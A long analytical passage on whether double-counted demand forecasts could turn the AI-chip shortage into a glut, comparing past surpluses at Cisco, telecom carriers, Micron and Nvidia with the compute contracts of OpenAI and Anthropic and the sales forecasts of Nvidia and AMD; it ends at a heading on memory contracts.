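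The designers' forecasts are equally wrong in every row. They cause a glut only if suppliers build chips or factories to meet them faster than demand grows. The claimed shares add up to 1.3, and the 10% safety margin raises that to 1.43 (1.3 × 1.1), so demand must grow by 43% to avoid a glut.

A new memory plant takes two to three years to build, and over three years, demand growth of less than 13% a year would absorb the whole 43%. Few people expect demand for AI chips to grow that slowly, so on this reading double counting looks almost harmless.

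But suppliers plan factories around future demand. If the 20 gigawatts is the labs' forecast for the year the plant opens, it already includes the growth up to that point. To use up the surplus, demand would then have to exceed an already optimistic forecast by 43%, or the plants would have to wait for later growth. At 30% a year, that would take about 16 months, during which their owners would be paying for equipment that nobody needed yet. A supplier's survival would depend largely on how much it had borrowed.

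A limit on one part of the supply chain can also move the surplus to another. An AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, so if the foundry can make processors for only 22 gigawatts while memory makers have prepared for 28.6, the memory makers will have spare capacity for 6.6. This would be true even if the labs wanted every chip they could get. Memory makers might switch some of that capacity back to ordinary memory, but they would probably sell it at lower prices.

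Some designers can miss their sales plans even when supply matches demand. If suppliers make exactly the 20 gigawatts of chips that customers want, designers that together planned to sell 26 will still fall 6 short. One may sell everything it planned to, while another is left with unsold chips that it ordered too early. The foundry can adjust more easily, because it can give one designer's place in the queue to another if it hasn't started making the chips.

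The example also leaves out prices, which would fall in a surplus and bring in some extra demand.

### What keeps a wrong forecast from becoming a factory

Suppliers can protect themselves by making buyers pay for what they say they want. Lee and colleagues describe a contract like those Hewlett-Packard and Sun used with their suppliers. The buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and then has to buy the final amount. Other companies reserve part of a supplier's capacity in advance. Prepayment gives more protection because the supplier already has the money if the buyer changes its mind.

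These contracts discourage deliberate exaggeration, but they are less effective against honest optimism. A designer that expects to win 40% of the labs' business will willingly sign for 40%. If all four designers in the example prepaid for what they had requested, the memory makers would be protected, but the designers would be left with 8.6 gigawatts of chips they couldn't sell. A firm order from a lab that can pay is therefore better evidence of final demand than one from a designer, which shows only how much the designer expects to sell.

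Better information would address the overlap more directly. Lee and colleagues suggest that suppliers should see the final customer's figures, or even that one company should forecast for the whole chain. For AI chips, labs would tell foundries and memory makers their total needs, and the suppliers could compare these with the designers' requests. This might not remove the swings altogether. Bray and Mendelson attribute about half of the amplification they found to news about demand that reached companies less than a quarter in advance, but another 30% to news that arrived more than three quarters ahead.

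Labs also have good reasons to keep their plans private. In *True Demand Framework for Demand and Inventory Transparency within Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Ulrich, Mester and colleagues (2025), who work at the chip makers Infineon and NXP, propose a way around this. Companies at each stage would answer a monthly survey, with encryption that reveals only the combined result. Because the survey is separate from the ordering system, nobody gets more chips by inflating an answer. This could work for car or phone makers, but it would be hard to apply to the labs. If OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two companies in a group, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

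A foundry can also ration scarce capacity according to past sales instead of current orders, as General Motors has long done with its dealers, so that customers gain nothing by ordering too much. But this favours whoever was largest last year, which in AI chips is Nvidia, and a lab's new in-house chip has no past sales. A foundry that wants several strong customers has to judge the newcomers' forecasts some other way.

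Suppliers can also protect themselves by discounting what customers say they need. In *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues inferred from an equipment supplier's behaviour that it treated a cancelled order as about twice as costly as a late delivery, and so started work late. In the invented example, a memory maker that cut every request by 30% would arrive almost exactly at the 20 gigawatts the labs need, but it would be hard to know that 30% was the right cut. If it cut requests by half, there would be a shortage, and the designers would have a strong reason to exaggerate more next time.

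*Sharing forecast information in a supply chain* (Ren, 2003) found that companies are more likely to keep sharing honest forecasts when they value long relationships, the industry is stable and over-forecasting is easy to detect. The AI chip industry is not stable, and some of the designers are new. Over-forecasting may be easier to detect than usual, though, because so much of the demand comes from a few buyers. A memory maker that doubts a designer's forecast needs to check it with only a handful of customers.

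## Past chip shortages that ended in surplus

Several times in the past 25 years, technology suppliers have built products for orders that then disappeared. Cisco is the best-documented case. It sells the routers and switches that direct Internet traffic, not chips, but in 2000 it was growing fast, its customers faced long waits, and some of them had placed duplicate orders.

### Cisco's vanishing orders

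Cisco's sales rose 55% in the year to July 2000. Cisco (2001) explained that it kept adding stock and capacity because demand beat its forecasts for most of 2000. By the end of that year, it was quoting delivery times of 26 weeks, according to eWeek's *Cisco Limping From Sudden Shortfall*.

MHL News reported that customers and resellers who were tired of waiting ordered the same equipment from several distributors. Cisco took the growing backlog as a sign of demand, stockpiled components and helped its contract manufacturers buy more. Its information systems were famous for giving managers real-time data, but managers could not identify duplicate orders from even an accurate count.

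Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, said growth went from 70% to below zero in January 2001. Cisco (2001) reported that sales fell from $6.7 billion in the quarter ending that month to $4.73 billion in the next. Sales then fell to $4.3 billion, 36% lower than six months earlier. Customers cancelled their duplicate orders, and new orders did not replace them.

In spring 2001 Cisco wrote off $2.25 billion of surplus inventory, nearly half of that quarter's sales. According to its annual report (*Exhibit 13*, 2001), Cisco had stocked up on parts with long delivery times and committed to buying more because of earlier shortages. By the end of July it had scrapped $105 million of the inventory and used only $49 million. Another $329 million of the charge covered purchase commitments, which Cisco settled for $129 million less than it had set aside. It did not expect to use the remaining inventory.

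Nobody has established how much of Cisco's loss came from duplicate orders. Erica Plambeck, whose model of duplicate ordering was inspired by the write-off, told MHL News that Cisco would have lost much less if it had recognised them. But she also called the model "not very realistic". It has one manufacturer and two distributors, and in one example the manufacturer builds 20% too much capacity. Cisco itself blamed the economy and a slump in telecom spending. Many of the newer phone and Internet carriers were running out of money, and Cisco had been lending some of them money to buy its equipment. Most plausibly, demand did fall, and the duplicate orders had hidden how little of it there was.

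When Cisco announced the write-off, it still expected its market to grow by 30–50% a year in the long term. A year later, Cisco (2002) reported quarterly sales of $4.8 billion, up 2%. That was still more than a quarter below the peak. Cisco's market value fell from more than $500 billion in March 2000 to about $60 billion in October 2002, and its shares did not regain their old high until December 2025, according to *Critical infrastructure for the AI era* (Estrada, 2026).

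### Why fibre ran so far ahead of traffic

The carriers that bought this equipment had made a much larger forecasting error. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) describes how new technology and deregulation set off a telecom boom in 1997, and how the bust began in 2000. During the boom, people across the industry repeated the claim that Internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. In late 2000, James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, cited this as proof that the supply of fibre could not keep up.

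In fact, traffic was doubling about once a year. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, capacity on US long-distance networks grew about 500-fold while demand grew about fourfold, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko in *What caused the telecom crash*.

His figures for 1997 explain why demand grew so slowly. The Internet used only a tenth of the bandwidth. Private data lines used 45%, growing at 40% a year, and phone calls used the other 45%, growing at 10%. Four years at those rates give:

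0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4.0

If Internet traffic had doubled every four months instead, it would have grown 4,096-fold in four years. Internet traffic, which accounted for a tenth of the network in 1997, would alone have needed about 410 times that network's total capacity, so a 500-fold expansion would have been about right. The builders' arithmetic was reasonable, but nobody had checked the growth rate they started from.

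When AT&T was a monopoly, it published traffic figures to persuade regulators to approve its expansion plans. Once carriers had to compete, they treated those figures as trade secrets, and none knew the total traffic or how fast its rivals were growing, according to a history by the optics society Optica. Altman similarly complains that demand was easier to tally when the industry had a single supplier of AI chips. However, he says chip makers overestimate their shares of demand, whereas the carriers overestimated the total.

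According to Odlyzko's figures, companies increased the length of fibre only about fivefold, roughly in line with demand. The rest of the 500-fold increase in capacity came from equipment that sent many colours of light down the same strand, which multiplied what each strand could carry by 100. Even a company that had laid a sensible amount of cable ended up in a glut. AI data centres face a similar risk, because running a model of given ability keeps getting cheaper.

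Altman answers that use will rise faster than the price falls. That did not happen with bandwidth during the boom. Odlyzko's examples, including the Swiss academic network SWITCH, show traffic roughly doubling each year even where there was plenty of spare capacity. Cheap capacity took time to fill because people needed time to find new uses for it. AI agents may find uses much faster than people with dial-up modems did, so the comparison does not settle the question.

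Odlyzko also found no crash in telecom services. Their total revenue was still rising while the companies that supplied the networks collapsed.

### Memory makers, twice in five years

Memory makers have gone from shortage to surplus more often than anyone else, and two of their recent downturns are relevant here because the same companies now supply AI chips. Prices of DRAM, the type of memory used to make HBM, rose by 19% in Micron's 2017 financial year and by 37% in its 2018 financial year. In the summer of 2018, Micron's quarterly sales reached a record $8.4 billion, of which it kept a record 61% after manufacturing costs.

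In September 2018 Micron expected the industry's cycles to be "more dampened" than before and planned to raise capital spending from $8.2 billion to about $10.5 billion, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2018 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2018). It said a few customers were running down their stocks, but called the adjustment limited and those customers' own sales solid. An index of the memory inventory cycle compiled by SEMI, the chip equipment makers' association, had already been falling since the end of 2017, as it had before slowdowns in 2010 and 2014.

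Three quarters later Micron's sales had fallen 43% to $4.8 billion. DRAM prices averaged 30% less in the 2019 financial year than in 2018, and prices of NAND, the memory used for storage, fell 44%, according to Micron's *10-K 2019* (2019). But DRAM still cost about 14% more than in 2016, and Micron stayed profitable throughout. Its quarterly sales didn't pass their 2018 peak until spring 2022.

The next downturn began almost immediately and was much worse. During the pandemic, people bought more computers and other electronics, and device makers built up stocks of memory. When device sales weakened, they used up those stocks before ordering more. Micron's quarterly sales fell from $8.64 billion in spring 2022 to $3.69 billion three quarters later, according to Micron's *Further reducing wafer starts to approach 30% in both DRAM and NAND* (2023). Sales for the full financial year fell by 49%,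 and the chips cost more to make than customers paid for them.

Micron estimated in its *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) that final demand for DRAM, measured in bits, would still grow by around 5% in 2023, compared with a long-term rate of about 15%. This slower growth, together with customers' surplus stock, was enough to halve the company's revenue. Prices fell so far because chipmakers with plants to pay for will accept very low prices rather than leave machines idle.

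Micron thought prices had reached their lowest point by September 2023. Its quarterly sales passed their 2022 peak about two and a half years later, in autumn 2024.

### Nvidia and the cryptocurrency miners

Nvidia had surpluses in the same two periods. Its graphics cards were designed for video games but also worked well for mining cryptocurrencies, which means earning new coins by doing large numbers of calculations. Nvidia sold mostly through card makers and retailers, so it could not easily tell whether gamers or miners were buying the cards.

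After cryptocurrency prices fell in 2018, shops were left with unsold graphics cards, and Nvidia had to wait for those to sell. Its gaming sales fell by 46% in one quarter, from $1.76 billion to $954 million, and its total sales did not pass their 2018 peak until mid-2020. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later fined Nvidia $5.5 million for not telling investors how much cryptocurrency mining had contributed to its earlier growth.

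Nvidia's gaming sales fell again in 2022, from $3.6 billion to $1.6 billion in two quarters, and the company took a charge of about $1.3 billion, mainly for surplus inventory and purchases it had promised to make. The drop followed heavy buying by both cryptocurrency miners and gamers during the pandemic, and Nvidia said it could not measure how much mining had contributed. Gaming sales took about three years to recover, but the company as a whole recovered in one because orders for AI chips arrived in 2023.

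### What became of the surplus

Whether a surplus is useful later depends mostly on how long the product lasts, and optical fibre lasts for decades. In June 2001 only 5% of the fibre in the ground was in use, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*, though part of the unused capacity was deliberate, since digging a trench costs far more than adding extra strands.

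The original owners got little for their networks. By the time of a 2002 Wall Street Journal article, there had been more than 60 telecom bankruptcies. Between 2000 and 2004, US companies sold over $30 billion of international networks to foreign buyers for about $4 billion, or 13 cents on the dollar, according to an OECD estimate cited by Caslon. Buyers at that price could charge very little and still make money.

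Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* (2006) reported that by April 2006 carriers were bringing idle fibre into use as households signed up for broadband. TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* credits the glut with making cloud computing viable as a business. This claim is hard to test because bandwidth would have become cheaper anyway, but cheap connections between data centres must have helped.

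The benefit was also uneven. Around 2013, much of the fibre laid during the boom was still unused, while companies were laying new cable to buildings and towns that the old networks did not reach, according to *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* in Communications of the ACM.

Surplus memory disappears much faster. In 2023 some of Micron's customers bought extra memory at prices the company called "unsustainably low". Micron cut the number of wafers it started by nearly 30% from the 2022 peak and moved idle machines to newer manufacturing processes. These need more steps per wafer, which permanently reduced the number of wafers the same machines could process. Micron expected the rest of the industry to lose capacity in a similar way. This made a later shortage more likely, since memory makers came out of the downturn with less capacity just as AI companies began to want more memory.

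Surplus AI chips would resemble surplus memory chips more than surplus fibre. Fibre laid in 1999 could carry far more traffic in 2013 with new equipment at each end, but a 2026 processor can only be improved by replacing it. Cheap chips could still help universities, start-ups and smaller AI companies for a few years, as long as rental income covered the cost of electricity. The rest of the data centre is more like fibre because buildings, cooling and power equipment can outlast several generations of chips, so a bankrupt neocloud's grid connection might be worth more than its processors.

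### Shortages without a bust

These cases are a biased sample, because people write histories of crashes and rarely of shortages that ended quietly. They also amount to only three separate episodes (2001, 2018–19 and 2022–23), since memory makers and Nvidia suffered at the same times, partly for the same reasons. The episodes show that orders can halve within three quarters and that well-run companies can miss the signs. They are not enough to estimate how likely a shortage is to end in a glut, because that would require a list of all shortages, including those that ended quietly.

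Cisco had another shortage around 2010, with a milder outcome. Delivery times were twice as long as normal, and resellers complained that Cisco was by far the worst supplier of the year, according to CRN's *Anatomy Of A Shortage*. They had as much reason to place duplicate orders as in 2000. Yet Cisco's annual sales kept growing, rising 7% to a record $46.1 billion in the 2012 financial year (Cisco, 2012). Annual figures can hide a bad quarter, but nothing like 2001 happened. One likely reason is that Cisco's customers were established businesses replacing and extending their existing networks, not new carriers spending borrowed money.

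The AI boom has produced another shortage, with GPUs already scarce by 2023. Nvidia's quarterly sales rose from $13.5 billion in mid-2023 to $96 billion in 2026. Anyone who had expected an imminent crash because of Cisco's history would have missed this growth. The shortage is not over and may still end in surplus, but it has already lasted longer than the whole rise and fall of memory prices between 2017 and 2019.

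### How AI chips compare

| | Telecom networks, around 2000 | Memory, 2018–2023 | AI chips, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main buyers | Many carriers, some financed by suppliers | Ten customers took about half of Micron's sales | A few AI labs and large cloud companies |
| Contracts | Customers could cancel duplicate orders | Few long contracts at fixed prices | More multi-year commitments, of varying strength |
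| Useful life | Decades for fibre, years for equipment | Older types still sell, but cheaply | Roughly three to seven years |
| Manufacturers | Many network builders | Three large DRAM makers | One dominant foundry, three HBM makers |
| Growth of final use | About 41% a year | About 5% in 2023 | Much faster so far |

Having few large customers or few suppliers did not prevent past surpluses. Micron sold half its output to ten companies, which should have made demand easier to check, but it still planned a large increase in spending just before its sales fell by 43%. DRAM had only three large makers during both downturns. Fast growth in final use is better protection, but it has to be measured against what suppliers are building. Telecom traffic quadrupled in four years, but suppliers had built for even faster growth.

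Memory makers and their investors argue that lasting changes in the industry, not a temporary shortage, explain the current high demand and prices. They point to AI's growing need for memory and to the extra wafer area that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses.

In May 2018, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in Bloomberg's *Micron CEO Touts End of Volatile Memory Cycle as Shares Surge* (2018) that data centres and AI had "muted" the swings in demand and that technical complexity was slowing the growth of supply, which he called "a structural change". Most analysts who followed the company agreed, believing that the few remaining memory makers would no longer flood the market to gain market share. Slides from Micron's *2018 Analyst & Investor Event* (2018) made the same case, but sales began to fall before the end of the year.

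Mehrotra correctly said in the same interview that AI in data centres was at a very early stage, and Cisco was right that the Internet would keep growing. But suppliers could not use these long-run forecasts to decide how much to make in the following year, which was the decision that cost them money. The argument about HBM is stronger than its 2018 equivalent because HBM physically requires more wafer, whether or not competitors show restraint. However, this limits supply only while customers want HBM. If they stopped ordering it, makers could use those wafers to produce several times as much ordinary memory, which could spread the surplus to phones and computers.

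The largest potential difference is in the contracts. In 2019 Micron warned that customers were reluctant to sign long-term contracts at fixed prices, and that it usually accepted orders on terms that could change to match the market at shipment. It therefore did not consider its order backlog a reliable guide to future sales. Firm orders would have spared Micron much of its 2023 loss, as long as its customers could afford to honour them, but many of Cisco's customers in 2001 could not have paid under any contract.

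## What buyers have committed to and what suppliers say they have sold

OpenAI has announced deals for nearly 29 gigawatts of AI chips, up from 26 in October 2025. It has also signed contracts worth about $710 billion with cloud companies, and much of that money probably pays to use the same chips. Anthropic's contracts total slightly less but are more binding. Chip and memory makers say they cannot keep up with demand. Nobody publishes what chip designers tell foundries and memory makers, so these figures are not enough to tell whether suppliers are double counting. They show how easily that could happen, and roughly how large an overcount would turn the shortage into a surplus.

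### OpenAI's deals

OpenAI does not publish accounts, so outsiders learn about its contracts mostly from its suppliers. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. (Duprey mistakenly attributes this statement to Huang.) She did not say how much of this is only planned. About a third of the total, 4.25 gigawatts, has a site in Ohio that will host only Nvidia hardware.

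| Supplier | Size | Years | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 12 GW | Through 2030 | Partly planned; terms undisclosed |
| AMD | 6 GW | From late 2026 | Agreed; cancellation terms undisclosed |
| Broadcom (Jalapeño) | 10 GW | 2026–2032 (estimate) | Announced plan; financial terms undisclosed |
| Cerebras | 0.75 GW, about $20 billion | Mostly after 2027 | Partly cancellable |
| Cerebras, further purchases | 1.25 GW | Through 2030 | Option |
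| Google (TPUs) | Not announced | Not announced | Stated plan |
| Oracle | $300 billion | 2027–2031 | Signed; cancellation terms undisclosed |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | 2025–2031 (estimate) | Signed; cancellation terms undisclosed |
| Amazon | $138 billion | Seven years for the first $38 billion | Signed; cancellation terms undisclosed |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | Through 2029 | Signed; partly cancellable |
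| TensorWave | 0.457 GW of AMD chips | Six years, from 2027 | Signed; cancellation terms undisclosed |

The trade publication Capacity gives the figures for AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave, and PitchBook (2026) gives the current total for Amazon. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz estimated the years for Broadcom and Microsoft. Parekh reported OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs at the end of October.

Cerebras's deal with OpenAI shows how a supplier can reasonably plan for more than its customer has ordered. Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, disclosed in its prospectus an agreement with OpenAI for 750 megawatts, according to Converge Digest. Claw Times, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI also has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts. Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy its shares, and they vest in full only if OpenAI buys 2 gigawatts, the total of the order and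 the option. Both companies therefore have a reason to expect 2 gigawatts, but OpenAI has ordered less than half of that. AMD made a similar offer, which lets OpenAI earn up to 10% of AMD's shares as it buys more chips.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of signed contracts for computing power, puts OpenAI's total at $730.4 billion. It found no cancellation terms for $688 billion of this, which equals the sum of the Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon contracts. OpenAI can partly cancel the rest, which are with CoreWeave and Cerebras. Outsiders therefore cannot show that any OpenAI contract is impossible to cancel. OpenAI may still be unable to cancel the three larger ones, and Capacity maintains that OpenAI's deals are contractual commitments, not letters of intent.

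### Which totals can be added

PitchBook's total for OpenAI is much higher than AIStockWire's, mostly because it includes $540 billion in chip deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom that AIStockWire leaves out. The total is $1.15 trillion in PitchBook's text, but the deals in its chart add up to $1.25 trillion, apparently because the chart includes $100 billion added to Amazon's contract since 2025.

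AIStockWire's approach is better, because OpenAI buys very little hardware itself. Its capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 was $46 million, enough to buy about eleven Nvidia racks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*, which cites financial statements seen by The Information. OpenAI also had about $665 billion of purchase commitments that did not appear as debt, mostly for renting data centres and chips. If this continues, other companies will buy most of the chips in OpenAI's deals with AMD and Nvidia and rent them to OpenAI. The chip deal and the cloud deal would then cover the same machines.

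One such deal came on 16 November, the day Altman spoke at Semafor. TensorWave, a small cloud company, agreed to provide OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD's MI455X processors for six years, as Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. TensorWave expects to start deliveries in the first half of 2027 and finish in early 2028, according to 每经网's *TensorWave与OpenAI签署六年协议，将提供457兆瓦AMD AI算力基础设施* (2026). TensorWave needs AMD's chips for the deal, so it may well be part of the 6 gigawatts that AMD had already announced. If so, adding the two deals together would count nearly $7 billion of chips twice, based on Tunguz's estimate of $90 billion for the 6 gigawatts.

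PitchBook's total also includes $100 billion for Nvidia. This looks like the sum Nvidia once planned to invest in OpenAI, rather than a purchase by OpenAI. OpenAI's purchases from Nvidia would be worth far more. Kress said Nvidia earns about $40 billion per gigawatt from its new Vera Rubin systems, so 12 gigawatts would bring in up to $480 billion.

Chip deals can reasonably be added together in gigawatts, because each chip has only one designer. Cloud contracts can mostly be added together in dollars, but they overlap when one cloud company rents from another, and Kress said hyperscalers were buying capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own. Adding chip deals to cloud contracts counts many of the same machines twice.

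### What has changed since the 2025 announcements

The clearest cut was to Nvidia's investment in OpenAI. A letter of intent for $100 billion became a $30 billion equity stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). But the planned purchases grew. Nvidia announced "at least 10 gigawatts" in 2025 and cited 12 gigawatts by August 2026, and Amazon's contract more than tripled.

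OpenAI has told investors that it expects to spend $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030, according to BTW Media's *OpenAI IPO turns compute procurement into a market test*. That is less than half of the $1.4 trillion Altman spoke of in October 2025. Some of the difference may come from stricter counting or from payments due after 2030, since most of the contracts have stayed the same or grown.

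OpenAI has kept adding suppliers. It announced its plan to buy Google's TPUs a few days before Altman told Samsung that demand had been double counted, and the AMD deal with TensorWave followed two weeks later. These deals divide OpenAI's demand among more suppliers but don't necessarily increase it.

In November Oracle said it had secured all the funding it needed for its current round of construction for OpenAI, some of it from Oracle's own suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). So Oracle is at least building data centres under its contract with OpenAI, the largest of OpenAI's cloud contracts.

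### Anthropic's contracts

Much more is known about Anthropic because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it on 10 November.

| Supplier | Size | Years | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Broadcom (TPUs) | 3.5 GW in one agreement; about $400 billion for all TPU commitments | From 2027 for the 3.5 GW | Non-cancellable minimum spend with Google |
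| Amazon (mainly Trainium) | More than $100 billion | Ten years from 2026 | Non-cancellable minimum spend |
| Microsoft | $30 billion when announced | Not announced | Non-cancellable minimum, with an exit for some undelivered capacity |
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month, up to $45 billion | To May 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice |
| Volta Infra (Norway) | $10 billion for 0.133 GW of Nvidia systems | Six years | Terms not reported |
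| TeraWulf (Kentucky) | 0.401 GW of data-centre space | 20 years; delivery in 2027 and 2028 | Lease |

The 3.5-gigawatt figure comes from Rallies' *Anthropic Tops $30B Run Rate, Secures 3.5 GW Broadcom-Google Compute Deal*, and Parekh took the $400 billion figure from Anthropic's filing. The Amazon figure comes from InterCapital, the Microsoft figure from Fortune (2025), the SpaceX terms from Verdict, and the Norwegian contract from Forkast. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found the Kentucky lease in TeraWulf's filing.

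AIStockWire counts $671.5 billion of Anthropic contracts and classes about two-thirds, $441.7 billion, as non-cancellable. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum sums whether or not it uses the computing power, and can leave only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can partly cancel another $218 billion. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. If AI use slows, Anthropic will take the first loss on its contracts with suppliers, who will lose money only if it cannot pay. Anthropic can cut the flexible part of its computing supply much sooner, and by late November it had already handed back some rented chips.

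Anthropic's commitments have mostly gone up. When Anthropic first filed for its listing, InterCapital could add up only about $145 billion, from three agreements. In September, details of the prospectus showed a compute bill of $518 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). The amended filing gives a total of $900.9 billion. Fuller disclosure explains part of this rise, but AIStockWire traced $245 billion to deals that Anthropic signed or changed after June. About half of the $900.9 billion is future rent on leases that had not started by the end of September, and some of those leases depend on the landlord getting finance or permits.

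A single order for Google's TPU chips can involve several companies. In one deal, a company set up for the purpose buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged its debt, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Cape Fear Advisors, which had to piece the figures together from four other companies' filings, puts the debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

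OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion in AIStockWire's tally. Microsoft comes third with $70.9 billion. The tally covers only contracts to buy computing power from someone else, so it leaves out data centres that companies build for themselves. This limits its support for Altman's reported statement to Samsung that only the two labs are driving large increases. Kress expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend nearly $800 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone. That spending serves both the labs and the hyperscalers' own products, and nobody has published the split.

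### Whether OpenAI can pay for all its chip deals

OpenAI's spending plan allows a rough test of Altman's claim. OpenAI's chip deals come to about 30 gigawatts, including the Cerebras option. Its 2026 budget of $50 billion pays for about 6 gigawatts at Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt.

If OpenAI's capacity grew evenly from 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 30 at the end of 2030, the company would pay for an average of 9, 15, 21 and 27 gigawatts in 2027 through 2030. That adds up to 72 gigawatt-years, or $612 billion at Epoch's price. Adding the $50 billion for 2026 brings the total to about $660 billion, 10% more than OpenAI told investors to expect.

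Epoch's price is what a data centre costs its owner, before any profit. Anthropic's Norwegian contract for Nvidia's newest systems works out at about $12.5 billion a year per gigawatt. At that price, OpenAI's bill would be about $950 billion. To keep to $600 billion, OpenAI would have to cut or delay between a tenth and a little over a third of the spending its chip deals imply.

The estimate depends heavily on timing. Tunguz assumes that the Broadcom deal runs until 2032, and if much of Jalapeño arrives after 2030, the gap shrinks or disappears. OpenAI could also raise its budget, and it has reason to, because it underestimated its needs this year. But on its current plan, OpenAI probably cannot buy everything that Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras hope to supply by 2030. Altman's statement that OpenAI will not buy every vendor's full output fits these figures well.

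### What Nvidia and AMD expect to sell

The day after Altman's warning, Nvidia reported sales of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, about twice as much as a year earlier. It expects $130 billion in the current quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). Kress raised the company's growth forecast for the financial year to January 2028 from 70% to 75%, though investors had wondered whether Nvidia would drop the forecast.

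In August she had said the figure was 70% because Nvidia could not get enough supply to meet customers' forecasts, which pointed to sales doubling. Huang said the real limit on demand was "a lot higher".

Double counting would show up in customers' forecasts. With Nvidia's sales this year set at 100, its customers' August forecasts for next year came to 200, and Nvidia now plans for 175. If the forecasts have not risen since August, real demand only has to be 12.5% below them for the shortage to disappear. In the study of chip equipment orders by Terwiesch and colleagues, nearly half of the buyer's soft orders never became firm. Nvidia is in a stronger position because every major hyperscaler has placed purchase orders for Vera Rubin, but Kress did not say how much of next year those orders cover.

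Forecasts from different customers can also overlap. A hyperscaler that plans to rent computing power from a neocloud may include it in its forecast, and the neocloud may also ask Nvidia for the chips to provide it. Nvidia may well correct for this double counting. Huang says Nvidia helps plan land, power and construction several years ahead, so it knows a lot about where its systems will go.

Nvidia's forecast looks reasonable next to its customers' budgets. Kress expected capital spending by the top five hyperscalers to rise about 63%, from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027. Huang said the other half of Nvidia's business was growing by 100% a year. If both halves grow at those rates, total sales will rise by about 81%, so Nvidia can reach the forecast 75% without taking a larger share of anyone's budget.

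AMD expects its sales to grow by more than 80% in 2027, according to Duprey, and its chief executive, Lisa Su, says demand is higher than supply. AMD's first Helios systems, which are racks of its newest processors, already run work for Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Some of these customers' demand may overlap, because Microsoft and Oracle rent computing power to OpenAI and may be using their AMD systems to serve it.

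Google's TPU sales are also growing quickly, and Parekh cites one analyst's estimate of $138 billion for 2028. Chip designers can all grow faster than the hyperscalers' budgets for a while if chips take a larger share of each data centre's cost. Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt, for example, rose from about $25 billion with its previous generation to $40 billion with Vera Rubin. That share cannot keep rising for long without reducing spending on the rest of the data centre or raising the total price.

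Kress also said the labs Nvidia supports with its balance sheet would account for roughly a quarter of its business next year. That is around $180 billion on the August forecast. This figure excludes lab demand that reaches Nvidia through a hyperscaler without such support, so the labs' full share must be larger.

Nvidia argues that its systems are "fungible", so it can send them to another customer if a lab changes its plans, as Fortune (2026) reported. This would work well if one lab lost business to another, but it would not help much if both labs cut back together, because the hyperscalers and neoclouds that rent to them would have spare chips at the same time.

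Custom chips make the designers' shares harder to predict. On the August call, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya asked Huang why Nvidia was financing labs that are developing competing chips. Huang replied that many such chips only run finished models for a single cloud or service, whereas Nvidia's systems handle every stage of AI work and are available in every cloud. He was certain the labs would remain customers. He may be right, but OpenAI has to pay for 10 gigawatts of Jalapeño and 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems from one budget. If Jalapeño works well, OpenAI can use it more for running models and order less from Nvidia or AMD. The exclusive site in Ohio protects 4.25 of Nvidia's 12 gigawatts from such a reduction.

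Nvidia has made very large commitments to its suppliers based on these forecasts. Its commitments for supply and capacity were $279 billion in August, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, and had reached $390 billion by November, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. If the two figures cover the same things, they rose by 40% in three months. The November figure equals about six quarters of profit at Nvidia's current rate. It is also nearly twice what Nvidia would spend on making its products next year if sales reach about $740 billion and it keeps the profit margin it expects.

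This is good news for Nvidia's suppliers. If Nvidia's forecast is wrong, it will owe them money for parts it doesn't need, as Cisco did in 2001. Nvidia is much more profitable than Cisco was, so it could probably pay.

### Memory contracts and Samsung's reply

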